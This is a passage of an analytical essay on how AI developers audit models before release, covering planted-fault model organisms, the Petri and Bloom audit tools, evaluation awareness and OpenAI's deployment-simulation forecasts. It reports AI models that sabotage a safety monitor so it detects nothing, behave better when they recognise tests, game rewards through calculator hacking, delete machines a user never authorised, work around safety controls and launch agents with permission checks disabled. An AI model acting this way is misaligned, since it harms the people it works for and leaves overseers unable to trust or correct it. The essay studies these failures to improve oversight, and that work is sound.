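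Pooling also produces more guesses, as many as a hundred from ten AuditBench runs, and somebody has to decide which ones to believe. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran into this problem when they tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two without this training. One saboteur, when asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, edited it so that it would never detect anything.

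Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor, Samuel Bowman, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would do that once in 32 attempts on average. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

Without Bowman, the audit would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but for two saboteurs it was not evident in the overall report or the average scores, because all five models, including the two benign ones, also misbehaved in other ways. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. More transcripts would have given him more examples to find, but would not have made the averages more useful.

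These saboteurs were fairly easy to catch because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide. One model's written reasoning referred openly to its "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. A model that recognised the audit as a test and behaved well throughout would be much harder to catch.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A miss rate measured on planted faults is useful only if auditors do about as well on faults that arise in ordinary training. There is good evidence that some planted faults are too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had each trained on a single narrow subject. They compared each model's internal activity before and after that training as it processed the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. The average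 difference still pointed to the subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference was linked to words such as "culinary".

An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general purpose as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to a uniform set of examples. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases it also made the model learn the planted behaviour less well.

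Later work found that this remedy is unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often with each method. One of their auditing tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Mixing in unrelated data made the habit clearly harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

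Detection rates depended heavily on the training method. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with the habit. Habits that the researchers worked into a model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, were also among the hardest to find. An auditing tool's success rate can therefore depend as much on how the test models were built as on the tool itself.

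These two studies mainly concern tools that look inside a model. The most successful AuditBench agents relied on the text the target model produced, so hidden traces in its internal activity would not have helped them. But the very high scores on document-trained models suggest that planted faults can also be too easy to find in a model's text.

Planting a fault can also make an audit unrealistically hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models that other researchers had trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. The training had damaged the models so badly that they gave no reasons even when asked, which left the auditor without evidence that a normal model would have provided. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The performance of one tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models that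 had recovered the most general ability.

Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases in 163 models of their own and had an agent audit them. Among models biased by a patient's race, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, but among models biased by gender, those that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less. Researchers therefore can't correct a miss rate for lost abilities by always adjusting it in the same direction. They recommend comparing every model organism with the original model on general knowledge, conversation and reasoning before using it as a test.

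After the first audits, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some AuditBench models continued past the end of their answers and also wrote the user's next message. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger training against confession. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

A planted fault may also be too weak to test an auditor. If a model hardly shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing has not necessarily missed anything. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, by how clearly each showed its stated behaviour compared with the original model, and used seven of them in their tests. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama models, all of which showed their planted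 behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

Planted faults may also be a fair test, or even a severe one. Ordinary training can produce faults that a model makes no effort to hide, such as flattery, while the AuditBench models were specifically trained to deny theirs. In the original model from Marks and colleagues, the bad behaviour followed from the hidden goal without direct training, which is one way a real fault might develop. Marks admits that the model was odd in other respects, and that an auditor who found one of its training documents would understand most of the answer at once. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model, so other researchers can test their own auditors on this kind of fault.

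The best argument for using planted faults would be a method that works on them and then finds natural faults too. Kane and colleagues have some evidence of this. They train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how readily the model picks it up. A model that already has the behaviour, even if it rarely shows it, should need less training. The method distinguished their own models with planted faults from sound models when ten ways of prompting for the behaviour had failed to do so.

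They then tried it on two open models with faults that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code it did not run. When they trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, Qwen3.6 made 64% as many false claims as it did after full training. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in this model. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two natural faults, which other researchers had already discovered. The auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before preparing examples of it, and suspecting the right one was often the hard part in AuditBench.

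Marks worries that researchers will develop auditing tools that work only on model organisms. He suggests also testing auditors on released models whose faults were discovered in use, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on programming tasks, and a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. These faults are realistic, but a recent auditor may have been trained on descriptions of them, and the list of faults used to grade it would omit any that users never noticed.

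## Automated audits of models whose faults are unknown

Before releasing a model, a developer has no list of its faults. Tests on planted faults give some idea of what an auditor might miss, but the developer still has to decide which situations to put the model in and what would count as bad behaviour. Anthropic's main tool for this is Petri, which Chen and colleagues used to check their trained models.

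Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. Until then, a researcher who wanted to know whether a model would blackmail someone to protect its goals had to invent a company, write its emails, build tools for the model to use, run the model and read the results. With Petri, the researcher describes the scenario in a paragraph and AI models do most of the remaining work.

### How Petri works

An audit starts from a seed, a short written description of a scenario and the behaviour to explore. In one set of audits, Anthropic looked at whistleblowing, where a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. The target model works as an autonomous agent in a fictional company and receives a routine task, such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting. Evidence of the company's wrongdoing is deep in its files.

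The auditor turns this outline into a conversation. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and then sends the request as a user would. When the target tries to open a file or search the company's email, the auditor invents the result. The target might write the summary, raise the problem with a manager or email a regulator. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.

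A judge then scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists 38 qualities that the judge can score from 1 to 10, including flattery, dangerous actions and awareness of being tested. The judge must explain each score in writing and cite particular messages. A full audit runs more than 170 built-in seeds for up to 30 turns each and usually takes a few hours. People then read the transcripts that the judge scored worst.

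Because the auditor writes the scenario's details, researchers can easily change one feature at a time to see what causes a behaviour. In the original whistleblowing scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 scored about 0.25. When the system prompt no longer encouraged the model to act independently, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05. Scores also tended to fall when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

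Some models tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. A single whistleblowing transcript could not have revealed this, so being able to vary a scenario easily is one of the clearest benefits of automation.

### Searching widely and measuring one behaviour

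Petri covers many behaviours with a few conversations each. Its companion tool, Bloom, tests a single behaviour that the researcher chooses. Bloom generates a set of scenarios for that behaviour and runs them with Petri's auditor and target. The aim is a measurement that other researchers can reproduce.

Suppose a developer can run 180 conversations. A broad audit might include five in which the target could flatter a user who is having a manic episode. If it does so in one, the true rate of flattery in such conversations could be from about 1% to 72%. If the developer instead uses all 180 conversations to test this behaviour and the target flatters the user in 36, the range narrows to 14% to 26%, provided the scenarios really differ from one another.

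The second approach works only if the developer already suspects flattery. It therefore makes sense to search widely with Petri first, read the worst transcripts, and then use Bloom to measure any behaviour that looks serious. Developers will probably not measure a behaviour separately if it never appears in the broad search.

### Audits in release decisions

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and publishes the results in system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also covered evaluation awareness and outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. By April 2026, the audit of Claude Mythos Preview included 2,300 sessions and about 30 measures, according to *Overview*, an independent summary of its system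 card.

UK AISI used an early version of Petri to build its own tests of Sonnet 4.5. Petri later became a major part of how the institute assesses whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, so that people would see its results as neutral. The handover makes the tool more independent, but it doesn't make the audits in the system cards more independent, because Anthropic still runs most of the evaluations of its own models and decides how to report them.

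The audits mostly compare a new model with earlier ones. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the automated audit. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify, but was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

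Although Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in the audit, the same system card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain about its models. A few real incidents therefore affected the risk rating more than a better score in a large audit. This seems reasonable, because earlier assessments had given Anthropic less reason to expect the behaviour in these incidents.

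The rating stayed at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. More audits can make the scores more precise, but they cannot settle how bad a score must be to change the rating or stop a release.

### Why recognisable tests defeat scale

A target model can often detect that a scenario is artificial. The user may behave implausibly, two tools may give inconsistent results, or an opportunity to misbehave may be too convenient. If the model behaves better as a result, the audit will underestimate how often the model misbehaves in real use.

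Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but does so with probability p when it believes a conversation is real. If a fraction u of the tests go unrecognised, the audit measures

measured rate = u × p

If the model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations (p) and fails to recognise 10% of tests (u), the measured rate approaches 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, as the number of tests grows. If it recognises every test, it will pass all of them. After a million tests, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in a million, although the true rate is still 1%.

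If the model fails to recognise a fraction u of the tests, a clean record over n tests gives an upper bound on p of about 3/(nu). With u at 1%, a million tests would give the same bound as 10,000 tests that all went unrecognised. But the developer does not know u, and the unrecognised tests may be the mildest, which give the model little reason to misbehave.

Evaluation awareness has become common. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in 10% to 15% of its audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Models do not always voice this suspicion, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

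A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity, and a judge then decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card and objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

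The objection matters because differences in awareness can distort comparisons between models. Suppose Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 both misbehave in 10% of the audit conversations where awareness of being tested doesn't affect their behavior, and never misbehave where it does. If awareness affects 32% of Opus 5's conversations and 43% of Mythos 5.2's, their measured rates would be 6.8% and 5.7%. The newer model's rate would be about a sixth lower, even though it was no safer.

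Some evidence suggests that models behave better in tests when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. For Sonnet 5, however, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour. The size of the bias probably varies between models and situations, so a developer cannot apply one model's correction factor to another.

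Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

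Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that behaves badly because it thinks nobody is real could wrongly think the same outside a test and behave badly there too. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, as *where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal activity because they cannot otherwise detect awareness that the model does not express.

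### Making audits more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two remedies for evaluation awareness. The first is a realism filter, a model that checks what the auditor is about to send and returns it for revision if it looks implausible. The second is a set of seeds rewritten by hand to add specific names and places and make opportunities to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the filter reduced voiced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%.

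The value of such a reduction depends on how often the model recognised tests to begin with. If it recognised 40% of them, a 47.3% reduction lowers this to about 21%. The share of unrecognised tests rises from 60% to 79%, which is at most as useful as running a third more tests. If the model recognised 99%, the same reduction raises the unrecognised share from 1% to about 48%. Matching that by running more tests would take about 48 times as many, which would be impractical. These examples assume that unvoiced awareness falls as well, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much it does.

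Most of the models in Anthropic's comparison misbehaved about as often in the more realistic audits as in the less realistic ones. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunities to act, which were better hidden. A more realistic audit can therefore find less misbehavior because models notice fewer chances to misbehave.

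How often a model says it suspects a test is an incomplete measure of an audit's realism, and asking the model afterwards whether the conversation looked real is not much better. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified genuine coding sessions as tests. They therefore gave a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was which. The realism win rate is how often the judge mistakes the audit for the real session, and it would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

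In the main experiment, the auditor asked the target to fix a bug, included a software test that was impossible to pass, and told the target not to change the tests. The average realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything and 32.8% when it could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 50 audits in each condition, a difference of less than roughly 20 percentage points could easily have been missed if the model cheated about half the time. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether a situation is real. In a similar experiment, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, though the uncertainty was large.

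A dangerous scenario is often enough by itself to reveal that it is a test. In one audit, the target learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with real prompts and tools, the realism win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the new seed raised it to only 19.3%. Real conversations about harmful subjects also looked like tests to the judge. The failures that worry developers most tend to arise in such unusual situations, so they are the hardest to test realistically.

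Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests from users, and the models voiced suspicion of a test only about 1% of the time. This suggests that models suspect a test less often in real dangerous situations than in tests, so their behaviour in tests may not be a fair guide to their behaviour there.

Developers can also use more computing power to make audits realistic. In one recent method, the auditor drafts a message, the target model comments on how realistic it looks, and the auditor revises it. The target then chooses the more realistic version, and several of these comparisons can run in parallel. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and halved how often the models said they were being tested. The gains slowed as computing power increased, and the win rates stayed below 50%.

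With these more realistic messages, the two Claude models behaved slightly worse and GPT-5.5 slightly better. When researchers spent a similar amount of computing power on longer audits, in which the auditor could try many approaches, the worst conversations were worse than those from the realism method, but less realistic. Longer audits are probably the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to find misbehaviour in current models. Realism matters more if the model may be hiding its behaviour, but the realism method then depends on that same model giving honest advice about what looks real.

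Anthropic describes another approach called Dish, an addition to Petri that runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use. In tests on coding agents, Dish raised the realism win rate for all five models but left voiced awareness and bad behaviour roughly unchanged.

### How far the judge agrees with people

An audit's scores also depend on the judge. In its comparison of models for Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran each of 181 seeds with two auditors and had one judge each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score every transcript. Each target therefore received 1,086 scores on each quality. Using judges from different developers reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but the scores still come from 362 conversations about 181 scenarios, and all three judges could miss the same kind of failure.

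A judge might also favour its own answers. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another part of the independent summary, reports that Anthropic used both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself as auditors and judges in the audit of Mythos Preview, and found no evidence of favouritism. That is little evidence that the judges were accurate, since two models from one developer may well have the same blind spots.

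Comparing the judge with human readers is a more direct check. When researchers compared Petri's scores for evaluation awareness with human ratings, they changed the judge to score one quality at a time and switched to the two models that agreed most closely with people. This suggests that agreement depends on the judge's instructions as well as the model, but the comparison covered only one of the 38 qualities. Treutlein and colleagues needed a human reader to identify two of their three planted saboteurs.

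People who read only the worst-scoring transcripts will notice false alarms but never a serious failure that the judge scored as harmless. As with Chen and colleagues' monitor, they would also need to read a random sample of the transcripts that passed, and they could still overlook a subtle failure.

### What a clean audit supports

A clean audit shows only that the model rarely did anything the judge recognised as bad in the scenarios somebody thought to write. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. For example, a developer could halve a model's average score by adding harmless scenarios.

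Only a few scenarios may be relevant to any one fault. If 12 of the 181 seeds give a model a real opportunity to commit sabotage, and it commits none in one run of each, its true rate of sabotage in such scenarios could still be as high as 22%.

A clean audit is better evidence against faults that show up in many situations than against faults that show up in only a few. A model that lies whenever a task goes badly would have many chances to do so in 181 varied scenarios, even if nobody wrote a seed about lying, but a model that sabotages only one company's research would probably pass. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the alignment assessment as one of four arguments that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe faults that affect their behaviour everywhere, and makes a separate case about faults that appear only in certain contexts. It also acknowledges that evaluation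 awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Audits are also too small to find very rare behaviour reliably. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found a few cases in which the model worked around safety controls, and even fewer in which it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic put these cases at less than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs. If a behaviour appeared in one audit session in 10,000, an audit of 2,300 sessions would miss it about 79% of the time, even if the model never suspected a test and the judge made no mistakes.

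## Predictions checked against behaviour in real use

A developer can check a forecast of how often a model will misbehave by counting the cases after release, whereas no later event shows what an audit score should have been. OpenAI makes such forecasts with a method called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

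### How deployment simulation works

The method starts with real conversations with the model currently in use, after software has removed identifying details. In each conversation, it picks one of the user's messages at random and deletes everything after it. The unreleased candidate model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 to look up train times, GPT-5.4 receives that request and the conversation before it, and answers in GPT-5.2's place.

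Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking check each new reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven are forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The share of replies showing a given behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. A separate AI audit looks for bad behaviour not on the list. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model.

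The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

### Forecasts registered in advance

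For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The researchers therefore made the forecasts behind the main GPT-5.4 results without knowing the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

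After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods they were comparing with their own, deployment simulation. Correcting the mistakes made deployment simulation look worse in both comparisons.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure error as a ratio:

error = the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, and the paper's figures for GPT-5.4 give the same median. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with this error would be either 6.7 or 15 in 100,000. Over 100 million replies, the developer would expect about 6,700 or 15,000 bad replies and get 10,000.

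The summary adds that the worst errors can be "roughly 10x larger". If the true rate were 10, a tenfold error would give a forecast of 1 or 100. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, which would give a forecast of about 0.5 or 210 for the same rate. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use | Error |
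|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

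The simulation's median error of 1.5 is also about the same as the error from simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, calculated from the same figures. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would predict better than this assumption, and the data did not support it.

The simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. It beat the no-change guess for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because a guess of no change is bound to do badly on the faults that changed most. A developer also can't know before release which faults those will be. Still, a warning is most useful when the change is large. The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

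### Comparison with difficult prompts

OpenAI already tests new models on "challenging prompts", real conversations that led earlier models to behave badly. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* cautions that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. These rates could still show whether a fault is becoming more or less common, so Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases.

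In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, where the simulation was right in all four and the prompts in two. Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the prompts, so they could not predict a change in either direction. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right 9 times and the prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times.

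The simulation is probably better at predicting large changes, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests. The registered test of how well each method predicted the exact rates gives a similar impression. If the simulation had no advantage, a result as favourable as the March forecasts' would happen about 13% of the time. For the April forecasts, the figure was 0.6%, or 4.7% after the corrections.

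### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI had not been tracking. The model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking and classes as reward hacking. Researchers later found the fault by auditing a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the audit would have warned OpenAI. The candidate model writes its own replies in the simulation, so the simulation can reveal faults that never appeared in the old conversations.

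This is the only test of whether the audit can find new faults, and it used a common fault that the researchers already knew about. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies, but this assumes that the audit catches any fault that appears at least ten times in the sample.

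Calculator hacking also produced the 21-fold error. From the forecast, OpenAI would have expected it to become much rarer in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation. Because the messages were the same, any difference from the real rate beyond chance had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without this problem the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

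Later results suggest that the fix helped but did not remove the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the same check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

### Whether models recognise the simulation

Models rarely mistake these conversations for tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read complete conversations and classify them. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests. The real conversations it misjudged were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

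GPT-5.2's written reasoning gives a similar result. It mentioned a possible test of the model's alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 27% of tests for scheming. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant suggested that tool errors and other surprises prompt these mentions, and that this is why they are less common in the simulation.

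Because deployment simulation uses ordinary conversations, it largely avoids the evaluation awareness that weakens automated audits. But few of those conversations give a model the chance to do anything very harmful. Ivanov reports building tests for scheming that are indistinguishable from real use, which would help fill this gap.

### Simulating coding agents

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting services on other computers. Those files and services will have changed by the time a developer repeats the task. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

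Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the result of each tool call. That model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. The realism win rate, which is 50% when a judge cannot tell simulated sessions from real ones, was 11.6% with none of these sources and 49.5% with all of them.

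OpenAI later used this method to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent inside the company. In the simulation, it took more actions than GPT-5.5 did of a kind that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real example of such behaviour, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it found an increase similar to the one in the simulation.

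This evidence is valuable because such actions can do more damage than a bad chat reply. But some of the simulated tasks came from staff already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result was only partly a forecast from an older model's conversations.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that milder misbehaviour was almost exactly as common as before, and argues that OpenAI had suppressed particular faults without fixing their cause. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit training that worked better on serious faults. A more basic problem is that OpenAI's graders have relied on models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and Astra is less likely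 than Sol to write down anything incriminating, so some of the apparent improvement may come from faults that the graders no longer detect.

### Checks by people outside the company

Only OpenAI can run these simulations on its users' conversations or see whether the forecasts came true. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

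The average includes much larger errors for the six faults that Sheahan and Carroll identified as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and calculator hacking. These errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other faults. Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to estimate how often a chatbot will produce hateful content, but it is a poor guide to how agents will behave.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious misalignment, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was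 also from OpenAI.

### When a forecast goes unchecked

A forecast is better evidence than an audit score only if somebody checks it, and the GPT-5.5 forecasts show how easily this can fail to happen. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would more often claim human experiences and give overconfident answers. OpenAI thought its graders might be wrongly flagging more of the new model's replies and planned to investigate. In *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, Mowshowitz replied that a developer without time to investigate has to assume the worst until it does. That seems right, because forecasts are of little use if the developer can explain away the bad ones.

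By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened in real use. It says it will make such checks a priority. To carry them out, it would need to keep each old version of the measurement running until the results are available.

When these checks are done, they test whether predictions transfer to real use and show how much to trust the next forecast. For GPT-5.4, 19 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of four, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 for a similar model suggests an actual rate of roughly 2.5 to 40 in 100,000, with a small chance of a much larger error.

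### What later observation cannot check

The same graders score replies before and after release, so a correct forecast is little evidence that they are accurate. Suppose a model deceives users in 20 of every 100,000 replies and the graders catch half of these cases. The forecast and the measured rate after release are both 10, so the forecast looks perfect although the true rate is twice as high. If the graders miss some kind of deception completely, both figures for it are zero. Users' reactions offer a partly independent check. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses models to search users' responses for signs that an answer was faulty, although users won't react to deception they don't notice.

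People may also use a new model differently, and the simulation only replays what users asked an older one. If the new model can run a user's finances and the older one could not, the old conversations will include few requests to do so. The simulation also generates only one reply, so it does not show how a conversation would develop. The tests so far covered successive versions of GPT-5, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

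Simulations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Researchers could lower this limit by making failures more common in the simulation and then adjusting the estimated rate, but only for failures that the old conversations can provoke.

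Some failures are so harmful that no developer can wait to see whether they happen. If OpenAI forecast that a model would never help to release a dangerous virus, only the disaster itself could prove the forecast wrong. A good record on hate speech or invented search results is weak evidence about such a forecast, because a model may have different reasons for each kind of behaviour. A scheming model might behave well in every ordinary conversation while it waited for a better opportunity.

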